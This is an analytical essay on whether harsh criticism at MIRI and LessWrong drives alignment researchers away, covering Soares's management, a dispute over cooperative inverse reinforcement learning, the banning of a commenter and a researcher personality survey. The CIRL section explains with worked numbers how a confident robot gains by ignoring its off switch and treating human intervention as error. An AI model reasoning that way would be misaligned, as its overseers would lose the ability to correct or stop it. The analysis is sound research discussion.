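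Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, reported in the thread that Soares no longer managed any staff directly and that new researchers would by default work under her, with no need to deal with him. Anyone who wanted Soares as a manager would first see accounts such as those in the thread, talk to people who had worked with him, and read his handbook. They would start with a trial period and could switch managers if it went badly. Thiergart also wrote that his exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour, and that he cared deeply about his colleagues.

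This is a better remedy than a warning alone, because a researcher can join MIRI without having to tolerate Soares. Only the people who choose him as a manager are still self-selected for tolerating him. Nobody in the thread reports how well the new arrangements worked.

Soares stepped down as executive director shortly before Kwa's project ended, but this is poor evidence that he lost the post because of complaints. Thoth Hermes, another commenter, quotes him describing the change as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since his colleague Malo had run MIRI day to day for years.

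### Does harshness drive out people who care?

Someone suggested that MIRI should avoid hiring people so sensitive to bluntness. Another commenter replied that people with thicker skin than 90 per cent of the population, and probably 99 per cent, had cried because of an intense conversation with Soares. The commenter guessed that many employees from the wider economy had no thicker skin but wouldn't have cried, because they would have cared less about the work.

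If this is true, harsh criticism hurts committed people more than indifferent ones. Anyone who counts thick skin as part of research ability should presumably count commitment too, and harshness may select for thick skin at the expense of commitment. But commitment also gives people a reason to stay, so the overall effect could go either way.

The earlier model illustrates the difference. Suppose again that half of all newcomers leave, so that the gain in any trait among those who stay is 0.80 times its correlation with staying. With civil criticism, commitment might correlate 0.4 with staying, which would make the stayers 0.32 SD more committed than the newcomers. If harshness cut the correlation to 0.1, the gain would fall to 0.08 SD. The stayers would still care slightly more than the newcomers, but most of the useful selection for commitment would be lost. They would care less only if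 the correlation became negative. At −0.2, for example, they would be 0.16 SD below the newcomers. These figures are invented, and seeing someone cry after a meeting isn't evidence for any of them, because that person may well come back the next day.

Another commenter called the claim itself extraordinary, saying they knew people deeply invested in their organisations' missions and couldn't imagine an intense conversation with a colleague reducing them to tears. They thought the first commenter had most likely misjudged how thick-skinned people generally are. The first commenter had judged this informally and gave no names or numbers. Turner also lists people crying while they talked to Soares about research, but he gives no numbers either, and he and the first commenter may have the same people in mind.

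A third commenter suspected that people were relating to Soares in particular in an odd way. Turner's and Brown's accounts fit this. Turner says he was especially upset because he used to admire Soares, and Brown was unsettled by the praise he heard around him. So the tears may have had more to do with who was speaking than with how much the listeners cared about alignment. These causes are hard to separate at a small organisation where the most committed people are likely to admire its leader. If admiration is the main cause, a harsh comment from a stranger on a forum should hurt committed newcomers much less than the same words from someone they admire.

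### What moved people on

Kwa cut his hours in March 2023 when he realised that the project was not producing enough concrete problems. He then planned to work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI systems, and control, which tries to keep them from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He wanted quicker feedback and saw a lot of good recent work in both. He said he felt annoyed or angry about the year but had little resentment towards Soares. He also thought the argument about Soares distracted from points that interested him more, such as how secrecy slows research. By his own account, then, he left this kind of theory mostly because of the research problem, though a mentor he found easier to question might have helped him find a better problem.

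Kwa was willing to change his mind in response to civil criticism. In a comment on the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, someone granted that it made sense for him to move to more concrete problems, then disagreed with many of his reasons for doubting this kind of theory. Kwa later added a note to the dialogue saying that a comment by the user aysja, probably the same comment, had changed his mind about how Einstein discovered relativity.

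Gillen planned to practise on similar problems and continue with two that still seemed promising, and Hebbar carried on with his own. Barnett was stepping back to work out what he believed. He wondered whether, if MIRI's view of alignment was right, the technical side was too hard and he should work on communication and politics instead. MIRI's conclusion about the problem may have discouraged him most, and a kinder mentor would have had to deliver it too.

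Manner mattered more for Turner and Brown. Turner reports losing enthusiasm for theory and for MIRI's circle, but he was still in alignment in October 2023 and mentioned the fellows he had mentored at MATS. He doesn't say whether he would have moved away from theory anyway. Brown had by then spent more than 18 months in another job in the same network of organisations and had seen none of the problems there that he describes at MIRI.

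None of them had left that world for good when they wrote, so survivorship bias affects this thread too. Turner says others wanted to speak out but had not yet done so.

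## An academic's dispute with LessWrong over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher at MIT, wrote on Twitter about an economist who published a paper on AI alignment, posted about it on LessWrong and got a discouraging response. As far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never returned to the subject. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged the story on Twitter, and the two argued for days. This was probably in 2025, since one participant mentioned the roughly two years since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A compiled version of the argument was online by February 2026.

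Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so most of the argument was about his own early work. As a graduate student, he co-wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which sets out a mathematical model called CIRL. He says people from the LessWrong community misread it for ten years.

### A goal that only the person knows

CIRL is a game in which a person and a robot receive identical rewards, which depend on a goal that only the person knows. In each round, both players receive R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ (theta) is the person's goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns more by watching the person. Both players get more reward if the robot works out θ, so nobody has to program the person to teach or the robot to learn.

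Suppose a woman makes one sandwich today, and a robot then makes ten for the days ahead. There is only enough cheese for today's sandwich. The robot knows that she likes cheese best and that her second choice is either ham or hummus, with equal probability. In fact it is hummus. A cheese sandwich is worth 3 points to her, hummus 2 and ham 0. If she makes herself a cheese sandwich, the robot learns nothing and has to guess, so the expected total is 3 + 10 = 13. If she makes a hummus sandwich, she gives up a point today, but the robot can infer that she chose it to show her second choice, and the total is 2 + 20 = 22. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a goal from a demonstration, assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible, so it doesn't allow for her making a worse sandwich to teach the robot more.

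Working out the best strategies is hard even in small games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that makes the calculation exponentially easier. In the larger games this let them solve, the person taught the robot, and the robot treated the person's actions as lessons.

### When the robot stops deferring

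*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), another of Hadfield-Menell's papers, applies the idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 2. If it leaves the switch alone and the person stops only bad plans, the expected value is 6. The robot does better by deferring because it learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

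This reason to defer weakens as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. With the same plan, deferring is still worth 5, well above 2. But once the robot is more than 90 per cent sure that a plan is good, it expects to do better by ignoring the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also argues that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person can be irrational.

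This leads to the main objection to relying on CIRL, which LessWrong writers call the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that has watched people long enough will have learned all it can from their behaviour. Even if it is still unsure of their goals, it has no reason to wait for their decisions once it expects to learn nothing more from them. This does little harm if the robot has learned correctly. But if its initial list of possible goals was wrong, it may become confident in a bad one and treat every attempt to stop it as human error, just when people need the off switch.

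Hadfield-Menell accepts the critics' point about the limits of CIRL, but thinks they were refuting a claim he hadn't made. He says he never thought CIRL solved alignment and never claimed it did in his papers. He meant it as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems and comparing proposed solutions. For example, anyone proposing a solution should be able to explain how the AI stays appropriately uncertain about its goal.

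### What the economist and Hadfield-Menell encountered

The economist's work argued that if x, then y, where y was some property of alignment. Readers could take it to mean that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky believed. Hadfield-Menell says that everyone "hounded" the economist about whether x was true, and that nobody discussed whether y followed from x. When the economist asked what the point of engaging was, Hadfield-Menell couldn't say he was wrong to ask.

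Hadfield-Menell describes much the same treatment of his own work, mostly in person. For years, people from the community came to his laboratory or found him at conferences to explain that CIRL wasn't a solution. He would agree, and they would keep arguing. He found this exhausting, and says it is part of why he kept his distance from the community. But he also says that he coped fine with the criticism, that those who engaged with him were typically wonderful, and that in person they often came round eventually. Although he avoided the forum, he stayed in alignment research, collaborated with people from the community and supervised some of them.

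He guesses that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who try to engage with LessWrong have a similar experience. This is weak evidence because an academic known to be critical of the forum will hear more often from researchers who were unhappy there. The figure may also include people who had a bad experience but stayed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Publish or perish* had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on the forum, and found it far superior to journals. He thought waiting for peer review slowed the exchange of ideas absurdly, while blog comments let everyone see the discussion.

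### Habryka's replies

Habryka first replied that nobody could check the story about the economist. He guessed that it largely misrepresented what happened, since in his experience as a moderator, aggrieved people rarely summarize both sides fairly. He also thought LessWrong was unusually good at separating "if x, then y" from the claim that x is true. Some caution was warranted, because the person who compiled the argument left out an example from an earlier day, saying that it hadn't really checked out. But Habryka later conceded that the economist probably should have received a different kind of feedback.

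Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, gave an example that people could check. He had posted an argument that explicitly assumed that several alignment problems interact strongly. Yudkowsky's comment opened with "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit thought the comment didn't seriously consider what would follow if the assumption were true. Habryka agreed that the comment was rude but didn't think it made this mistake. Kulveit kept posting, but he could easily imagine someone giving up after a reply like that to a first post.

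Habryka's main point about CIRL was that Hadfield-Menell had never posted about it on LessWrong. The forum had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on the subject, and Habryka said he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought people would have engaged in depth and quickly understood if Hadfield-Menell had explained his view there. Damon Sasi, another participant, similarly argued that Hadfield-Menell admitted people came round in person, yet had never tried posting. Hadfield-Menell answered that he hadn't posted because he expected replies like the one Kulveit got. If he was right, the forum lost him before anyone there could treat him badly, and its comment threads would hold no record of the loss, but if he was wrong, he was put off by a reputation worse than the treatment he would have received.

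Habryka also said that the critics were mostly answering Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's much better-known co-author, who made stronger claims. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* lists the three principles of Russell's approach: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. Habryka said Russell promoted this as a new framework for developing AI in general and didn't engage with the objection about deference. Habryka quoted a statement by Russell or his colleagues that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about their objective. But in the example above, a robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan is still uncertain, and it does better by ignoring the switch. The statement therefore holds only if people don't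 make the kind of mistakes in that example, and critics were right to press the objection.

This explains much of the misreading, though perhaps not all of it. Hadfield-Menell pointed to a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey that responded to one of Hadfield-Menell's 2017 papers. He thought Carey's introduction would lead readers to conclude that the 2017 paper had ignored what happens when the robot's model of human goals is wrong. That paper had in fact analysed the question, so a mistake about its contents can't have come from Russell's public statements.

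The two men also disagreed about how to interpret research. Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge his ideas by his papers, as reviewers in his field do without seeing the authors' names. He said that ignoring this norm keeps trained researchers away from LessWrong. Habryka wanted to use everything he knew, including talks, books and what co-authors said, because a formal model rarely explains why anyone should care about it. Hadfield-Menell's complaint here is about how people interpret work rather than how harshly they criticize it, since they could follow Habryka's approach politely.

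Neither man was always courteous during the argument. After a newcomer to the thread doubted that CIRL was still useful, Hadfield-Menell called him unserious. Habryka later spent over an hour writing a conciliatory summary, in which he granted that Hadfield-Menell's own use of CIRL had received little engagement and that many people had probably made some mistake. Hadfield-Menell declined to read it because it began by disputing his account of academic norms, and Habryka then insulted him.

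### Misreadings inside academia

Lawrence Chan, who did his doctorate at Russell's centre in Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), partly agreed with both sides. He thought LessWrong had engaged with CIRL a great deal, but not very well or charitably, and that the typical commenter probably hadn't read the paper. He also thought MIRI deserved some of the blame for handling the work uncharitably. But on the substance, he cited an informal CHAI survey in which two thirds of those asked sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell.

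Chan disagreed with Hadfield-Menell's claim that academics had no trouble understanding the idea. Reviewers kept treating CIRL as an algorithm, though its authors meant it as a framework for analysis. Chan said reviewers savaged one paper that compared ways of learning human goals because they thought it was proposing a method. Some people at CHAI made the same mistake.

The published literature supports him. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), an academic survey, lists CIRL among methods for learning from demonstrations. It suggests that people may find it easier to demonstrate a complicated task well than to teach it to a robot optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. That is a sensible point about a training method, but it has little to do with using CIRL to analyse alignment. Readers had some excuse for treating CIRL as a method,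 since Chan places the shortcut by Malik and colleagues closer to an algorithm, and Hadfield-Menell and Russell co-wrote that paper.

Hadfield-Menell grants that other machine-learning researchers also engaged with the work in a shallow way, though he thinks they could at least understand it from the paper. If they misread it too, misreading alone can't explain why he felt at home among academics and unwelcome on LessWrong. Persistence may have mattered more, since he describes people from LessWrong seeking him out for years to argue and makes no such complaint about academics. Chan estimated that spending about 25 hours applying CIRL to alignment schemes that LessWrong's readers already cared about would have helped substantially with the misunderstanding, and he was sorry that he hadn't done it.

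### Selection by shared assumptions

Hadfield-Menell's complaint is mostly about assumptions, while the complaint this report examines is mostly about manner. He believes that many people on LessWrong treat it as beyond question that an advanced AI will be perfectly rational and fully informed, even about its own goal. Such an AI would have no uncertainty to make it defer. He once told Yudkowsky that the problem probably can't be solved under Yudkowsky's assumptions, and he thinks the natural next step is to question them. Someone who thinks the assumptions are true will think a model without them avoids the hard part.

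Modern alignment research grew out of Yudkowsky's work, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his writing with bringing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A group with this common origin may well share assumptions, and selecting for agreement could keep it uniform even if nobody were rude. Suppose 60 of 100 newcomers share the forum's assumptions, and the other 40 are equally able and equally tolerant of harsh criticism. If 60 per cent of those who agree stay, but only 30 per cent of those who disagree, 36 and 12 people remain, and the dissenters' share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Those who stay are on average as able and as thick-skinned as the newcomers, but they have fewer approaches between them.

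Three first-hand accounts fit this pattern:

- Michael Cohen designed an AI agent and proved that, under certain assumptions, it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. He says LessWrong's readers showed little curiosity about it, though nobody was rude to him.
- Herbie Bradley read the forum for over a decade without taking part, because he thought its founding assumptions about AI and its standards for published work were wrong.
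- Rohin Shah, who wrote a series of posts on how AI might learn human values, reported that the chapter containing his actual view got fewer upvotes than most of the earlier material, which fitted readers' assumptions better.

All three have other possible explanations. Habryka thought Cohen's paper got little attention because it was dense, and said equally dense papers with gloomier conclusions get little attention too. Bradley also disliked academia, and thought reasonable discussion of AI now happened only in private chats and documents. Any series tends to lose readers in later chapters, although some of Shah's less popular posts were in his first chapter.

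A defender of the forum can also argue that choosing good assumptions is part of research ability. Habryka made a version of this argument when he said that "if x, then y" isn't a very valuable question when x is very unlikely. If the forum's assumptions are right, losing people who reject them may do little harm. But the people who remain would be judging this by the assumptions they share. Hadfield-Menell adds that useful theory often starts from simplifications everyone knows are false.

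One participant in the argument said that many LessWrong commenters had been aggressive towards unorthodox ideas, particularly about aligning AI using methods close to existing ones. If dissenters face harsher criticism, they need thicker skin than people who agree, so selection for thick skin and selection for agreement reinforce each other. Hadfield-Menell said that once a researcher sees that the critics aren't really engaging, continuing is a matter of "pain tolerance and motivation".

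Andrew Critch, who says he left MIRI around 2017 to rejoin academia, also thinks posting on LessWrong takes a thick skin, in his case against bad arguments. When he writes that something would help with AI risk, people reliably reply that it won't be enough. He therefore states at the top of a post that the proposal isn't sufficient to save the world, which he estimates prevents about three quarters of such comments. A newcomer who doesn't know to do this gets all of them. Critch thought the forum had become considerably more welcoming since GPT-4, and he hadn't given up on it.

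### CIRL's own researchers

The history of CIRL seems to count against the idea that harsh criticism excludes researchers. Habryka says five or more people worked on it full time for many years, which he considers too many for such an unpromising idea. He adds that CHAI recruited many very smart people from LessWrong's wider circle, most of whom later thought the work hadn't been the best use of their time. The forum's objections didn't stop the research, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* was still reworking the off-switch model in 2025.

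But these researchers had supervisors, colleagues and a well-known professor behind them, so they didn't need the forum's approval. Hadfield-Menell doesn't say whether the economist had similar support. If he didn't, his case fits the claim that the people who stay are better connected, although connections helped the CIRL researchers by making the forum less important to them. Either way, we can't tell from the number of people working on CIRL how many outsiders with similar ideas gave up.

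Shah is better evidence against exclusion, because he stayed on the forum itself. He said he didn't really share the assumptions of most of its readers. Yet in Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he debates Yudkowsky at length, and he asks Yudkowsky and another participant to check that his newsletter summary doesn't misrepresent their arguments. Years later, as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Shah was still discussing technical work in the forum's comments. He too had been at CHAI, so his case shows that a well-connected dissenter can stay but doesn't show how an unknown one would fare.

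Hadfield-Menell's experience may also affect people who have never posted on LessWrong. He says it influences how much he cites the site and whether he recommends it to his students, and that he does not want to put them through an argument like this one.

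## LessWrong's ban of a persistent critic and the authors said to have left

Hadfield-Menell stayed away from LessWrong because of its reputation for hostile replies. In 2025, Habryka banned one commenter, Said Achmiz, for three years. Habryka thinks few people have shaped the site's culture as much as Achmiz. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) writes that when he asked people about the site, more than half the time they gave one of two answers. Some praised it for forcing them to get their arguments in order. Others complained that commenters tore apart some minor point and implied that the author was stupid. When he asked how they had formed these impressions, he often found that a comment by Achmiz had played a large part.

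The moderators had argued with Achmiz for about seven years, and Habryka says he spent around a hundred hours on it in almost every year. In 2018 they threatened to suspend him if he kept asking other people for long explanations without making a similar effort himself. In 2023, after a quarrel between Achmiz and another prolific author, Duncan Sabien, they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Four of the arguments about his conduct total roughly 190,000 words.

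The ban took so long partly because Achmiz was useful. He built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong, and a website for Yudkowsky's early essays. Habryka says this work substantially raised the threshold for banning him, so in this case being well connected helped the critic stay.

### How one critic can wear authors down

Achmiz rarely insulted anyone, and by Habryka's account the harm came from a series of comments that each looked harmless. Achmiz would ask a short question that implied the author had been careless. The author would write a long answer, Achmiz would call it inadequate, and the author would try again. If the author then asked what standard he was applying, Achmiz would say he was only discussing the subject, not judging anyone. The author would give up, feeling that many people on LessWrong hated them, and probably wouldn't post again.

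This can happen because criticism takes less time to write than to answer. Habryka guesses that a satisfactory reply takes about five times as long. If a newcomer has three hours a week for writing and a critic leaves four questions that took ten minutes each, answering them takes 200 minutes and leaves no time for a second post. Readers also expect the author to respond, but they don't think less of a critic who drops out at any point. Habryka doubts that votes correct this imbalance, because by about the third reply only moderators and a few very active users still vote. He doesn't look at individual votes, so this is also a guess.

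If he is right, such exchanges select for spare time and a willingness to leave questions unanswered at least as much as for thick skin. An able author with a demanding job might be among the first to stop posting.

One of his examples is a 2018 post by Benjamin Hoffman about how to explain things. Hoffman complained that conventional teaching had little connection to how students run their lives, and that it didn't resemble the skills in stories about time travel or Robinson Crusoe. Achmiz put the two passages side by side and added only "Hm." He later explained that he thought adventure fiction was a poor guide to teaching real skills. They then argued about whether Hoffman's explanation of yeast would enable a reader to make hard cider. Hoffman thought it would, and Achmiz cited instructions warning that naive methods give poor results. Hoffman eventually gave up in frustration and planned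 to delete similar threads.

Habryka says that Achmiz put little thought into the rest of that thread. Achmiz may well have worn the author out, but Habryka's claim seems to be wrong. Achmiz counts more than a dozen further comments of his own, totaling almost 6,000 words. Davis (2026), a friend of Achmiz, points out in a long reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, that Habryka called one of them a great comment at the time.

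Habryka also quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that if an author ignores a simple request for examples or definitions, readers should regard the author as ignorant. Davis replies that Achmiz explained the same day that other people could answer instead, and in 2023 told people to ignore comments they found useless. But Achmiz still thinks readers are right to think less of authors who habitually leave good questions unanswered. An established author can probably tolerate that, but a newcomer may not know which questions other readers consider good, and so may feel obliged to answer them all.

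### Which authors left?

In a footnote to the announcement, Habryka says that many top authors named Achmiz as one of their main reasons for not posting. In a 2023 comment, a user who was apparently Sabien said that one person, clearly Achmiz, was more responsible than anyone else for driving away more than a dozen high-quality authors, but didn't name the authors.

Achmiz answered that such claims had proved dubious when anyone investigated them. About two months before the ban, Habryka had said that Achmiz discouraged him, Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand and dozens of other authors. When Davis checked some of these names, Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him, though he later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation around 2019. Davis couldn't reach Yudkowsky.

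Falkovich wrote in 2018 that he used to find Achmiz disagreeable, but came to feel positively about him after learning that he was disagreeable on purpose. He no longer took the criticism as a sign that Achmiz hated him. As with Brown at MIRI, his tolerance for harshness depended on what he thought motivated it.

Other authors did complain in public. Their karma (the total from readers' votes) and their Curated posts (those the moderators chose to promote) give a rough idea of what the site would lose if they left.

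| Author | Record on LessWrong | Public statement about Achmiz | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | 14,000 karma, 16 Curated posts | Kept an essay off the site because of him | Put the essay elsewhere and later largely left |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | 22,800 karma, 12 Curated posts | It would be good if he left | No reported departure |
| DirectedEvolution | 12,500 karma, 144 posts | One of three users who made the site worse for them | Did not favour a site-wide ban |
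| Gordon Seidoh Worley | 10,000 karma | Good and bad experiences | Barred him from his own posts, then considered relenting |
| philh | 7,800 karma | Often very annoying, occasionally valuable | Barred him from some posts and stayed |
| Trinley Goldenberg | 5,700 karma, 2 Curated posts | An unpleasant sense of sneering | Still there to welcome the ban |
| Lukas Gloor | 4,000 karma, 5 posts | His questions were among the most off-putting things about the site | A year later, had liked a few of his comments |

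Sabien is the only clear case of a prominent author who withheld work because of Achmiz. Sting (2025), in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?*, looked for others with more than 5,000 karma and found none in the announcement or the comments on it. Sting pointed out that this search suffers from survivorship bias, since anyone who had left for good wouldn't have commented. To avoid repeated arguments about the ban, Habryka then moved Sting's question from its own page to a comment under the announcement, where fewer potential witnesses probably saw it.

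The moderators also received private complaints. In 2023 one of them, Raymond Arnold, recalled seven complaints from people outside the team with more than 2,000 karma. One said Achmiz was why they had left a few years earlier, and three or four called him a central example of what made them take part less. These figures, which outsiders can't check, suggest a few discouraged authors and one departure, well short of a dozen. Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis objects that if the comments were as damaging as Habryka thinks, prominent authors should have complained, so whether they did is a fair test of the damage.

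Hoffman's case is less clear. In a comment on *Three missing cakes or one turbulent critic*, Habryka guesses that Achmiz played a non-trivial role in Hoffman's departure. But Hoffman published more than 20 posts in the two years after his quarrels with Achmiz, including two that the moderators Curated, and then published none for nearly two years.

Some of the evidence is even vaguer. *sunwillrise's Shortform* lists Richard Ngo, gwern and Sabien among authors who post less or have left, and sunwillrise suspects that Achmiz helped push away something they brought to the site. The list also included an author whose farewell turned out to be an April Fool's joke. Achmiz is unlikely to have driven gwern away, because he has helped with gwern's website.

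Sabien had written 60 or 70 essays for LessWrong over eight years, and by 2023 he expected each new one to spoil his next four days. He placed himself among the most sensitive fifth of people, perhaps even the most sensitive tenth. He is a plausible example of an able author with thin skin whom criticism eventually wore down. LessWrong lost him as an author, but he could still publish elsewhere, and readers followed him. One person who commented on the ban had since joined the circle around his writing.

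The ban may also have driven people away. One commenter said they were deactivating their account and leaving for good in protest. Alicorn, who had 30,000 karma and had been visiting the site for sixteen years, said it would now leave a bad taste in her mouth. Judging by public statements alone, about as many people left because of the ban as because of the critic.

### The case for the critic

Davis values Achmiz's refusal to pretend to understand. Davis once emailed him a passage that readers had misunderstood. It contained an analogy Davis was very fond of, and Achmiz kept pointing out where it failed. Davis finally cut the analogy, which made the passage duller but clearer. He thinks most people would have noticed how much he liked it and told him what he wanted to hear.

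Davis argues that a forum can only force people to get their arguments in order if someone points out their mistakes, including ones they consider unimportant. He thinks that tolerating this is a learnable skill that helps people reason, and that a site about reasoning shouldn't silence critics for the sake of people who lack it. He also argues that people who care whether they are right want hard questions, so a site that bans the person asking them will be left with people who don't care.

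This argument is close to the earlier objection that thick skin is part of ability, except that Davis expects people to acquire it. That would justify the losses only if enough people who face hard questions toughen up and stay. Davis has done so and has written more than 100 posts, nine of them Curated, but nobody in the dispute counted how many people left instead. He also admits that he would probably have taken a while to notice if Achmiz had simply found another hobby.

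Vaniver, who sits on the board of the organisation that runs LessWrong, answered with the example of the Royal Society. He thinks its early members took manners seriously because they needed people to keep attending and supplying data. He argues that upsetting contributors does some harm and that Davis and Achmiz give this harm no weight, though he doesn't claim that feelings matter more than the truth. One commenter thought the decisive question was whether places known for intellectual progress generally have harsh criticism, and whether they need it. The commenter found it strange that so few people were interested in this.

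Critics' incentives also matter. Wei Dai, a long-standing member, expected the ban to reduce criticism rather than improve it. When a comment shows that a post is wrong, readers soon forget both, but a mistaken comment stays visible under a popular post. Asking a quick question is safer for the critic than making a long argument, which may be why critics ask so many questions. Habryka replied that he writes plenty of criticism himself and would be keener to do so without exchanges of this kind.

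Davis's preferred remedy, letting authors bar a commenter from their own posts, already existed, and eight users had barred Achmiz. But an author needs 50 karma to do this on a personal blog post and 2,000 on a post promoted to the front page. Newcomers have too little karma for either, so the remedy mostly protects people who have already stayed. Davis says in a footnote that the site could probably lower or drop these requirements.

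### An argument older than the ban

LessWrong users were already arguing about this before the site relaunched in 2017. One complained that the site was limiting itself to "TOUGH GUYS who can HANDLE CRITICISM". Another asked whether incessant criticism had ever driven away a really valuable contributor.

The best example anyone offered of an author who had left was Scott Alexander, who had moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. He had called writing for LessWrong a chore, but he blamed its demands for airtight reasoning, careful references and relevance, along with its bans on politics and most humour. A polite forum could impose all of these restrictions. He went on to reach a large audience, so his departure was a loss to the forum but not to the wider discussion.

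Someone else in that thread had held back posts because they expected banal criticism, meaning comments that were correct but didn't matter. They didn't think they needed to toughen up, and said they would have found a justified and insightful attack valuable, if unpleasant. Counting departures wouldn't distinguish such people from those who can't bear harshness.

### People who never post

The testimony most relevant to alignment comes from someone who wrote to Yudkowsky after he published a very pessimistic post in 2022. They wanted to understand the state of alignment and discuss it as a layperson, but said they would never post their questions and criticisms on LessWrong. They expected a condescending reply, if not from Yudkowsky, then from someone who had learned from his example.

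A comment in the same thread described how this could deprive the field of good ideas. If a leading figure says that people with low-quality ideas are overwhelming the field, newcomers can't tell whether he means them, so even those with something to contribute may keep quiet if they are unsure of their work. Weak researchers who never doubt themselves will still post, so this selects for confidence.

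Another reader said they had drifted away from LessWrong years earlier, mainly because they would have had to learn so many concepts. They attributed about an eighth of the decision to fear of Achmiz, and said they were more likely to try again now that he was gone. Someone had encouraged them to tell this story under the ban announcement, but had also offered $5 to anyone who disagreed with the ban and came to say so.

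Newcomers now also have to get past the moderators. Vaniver says the team screens new users, and that this has become much more demanding because chatbots direct people to post on LessWrong. Davis found 11 posts that moderators had unlisted after belatedly noticing that the posts broke the site's rules on machine-written text. A new user whose writing is confusing or incoherent may not get in, or may face limits on how often they can post. A rejection is more like a fellowship's rejection letter than a savage comment thread, though it is less private because rejected posts go on a public moderation page. Screening also means that fewer newcomers will reach the critics, and that those who do will already have satisfied a moderator.

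### From a forum to a research field

Most of this dispute had little to do with alignment. Hoffman and Achmiz argued about teaching and yeast, and Sabien argued largely about rules of discussion. None of the authors in the table said that Achmiz had put them off alignment research. Researchers at laboratories and universities can do their work without the forum, as those working on CIRL did. So even if LessWrong had lost a dozen good authors, the field might have lost very few researchers, and most of those would have been people without a mentor.

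Habryka's account of how authors tire applies better to alignment research than the individual cases do. A newcomer's alignment scheme will usually contain undefined terms and claims without examples, so a critic can easily ask questions that take hours to answer. Builder-breaker review divides the work more evenly, because the breaker has to produce a detailed counterexample. A critic who had to do this could hardly raise four objections in forty minutes, and the newcomer would learn more from each one.

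LessWrong's records could be used to test whether exchanges like these stop people from posting. Among people publishing their first alignment post, someone could compare those who received a comment from Achmiz with similar authors who didn't, and count how many in each group posted again within a year. The groups would still differ somewhat, because he presumably chose posts with vague or unsupported claims, and their authors may have been less likely to return anyway. His three months under a limit in 2023 would help, because he could still ask his first questions but not continue the long exchanges that Habryka blames. If those exchanges were the problem, a larger share of the authors he questioned in those months should have posted again.

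## What surveys say about the personalities and backgrounds of alignment researchers

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran a personality survey that roughly 125 alignment researchers answered. They were more prone to anxiety and low mood than the general population, which goes against the simplest version of the complaint, that harsh criticism has kept mainly thick-skinned people in the field. But the "general population" was a group of Brazilian volunteers, and the survey didn't cover people who had left the field.

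### Who answered

AE Studio recruited almost all of the researchers through a LessWrong post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, which asked for 10 to 20 minutes and promised a $40 donation to an alignment organisation for each eligible response. Only researchers working on a current grant were eligible. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that most respondents were under 30, about 40 per cent had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

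This method misses most of the people the complaint is about. Someone who gave up after one harsh thread had no reason to answer, and neither did a working researcher who avoids LessWrong, as Hadfield-Menell does. Newcomers without a grant could respond, but their responses didn't earn a donation to charity.

The sample may also include people with only a slight connection to the field. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer report that also covers a second survey, one respondent said he had heard about the alignment survey in AI Safety Camp's chat group. He had a strong motive to take part because the camp was short of money, but he wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations. The company replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp, and that about three quarters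 had worked on alignment for over a year. The commenter also noticed that researchers who had published a paper were less keen on pausing AI development than those who hadn't, but he saw no such difference in personality.

### Neuroticism and the Brazilian comparison

The survey measured the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism. Alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the comparison group on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and the gap was largest for neuroticism. They scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but the difference was not significant.

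Berg and colleagues rank these gaps without stating their sizes in the text. The numbers of people give a rough lower limit. With 124 researchers and 3,565 people in the comparison group, an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level needs a difference of about

1.96 × √(1/124 + 1/3,565) ≈ 0.18 SD.

The gap in neuroticism was therefore probably at least 0.18 SD, and the shortfall in agreeableness was smaller than that. The company published the anonymised answers and its code in *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can calculate exact effect sizes and make a fairer comparison.

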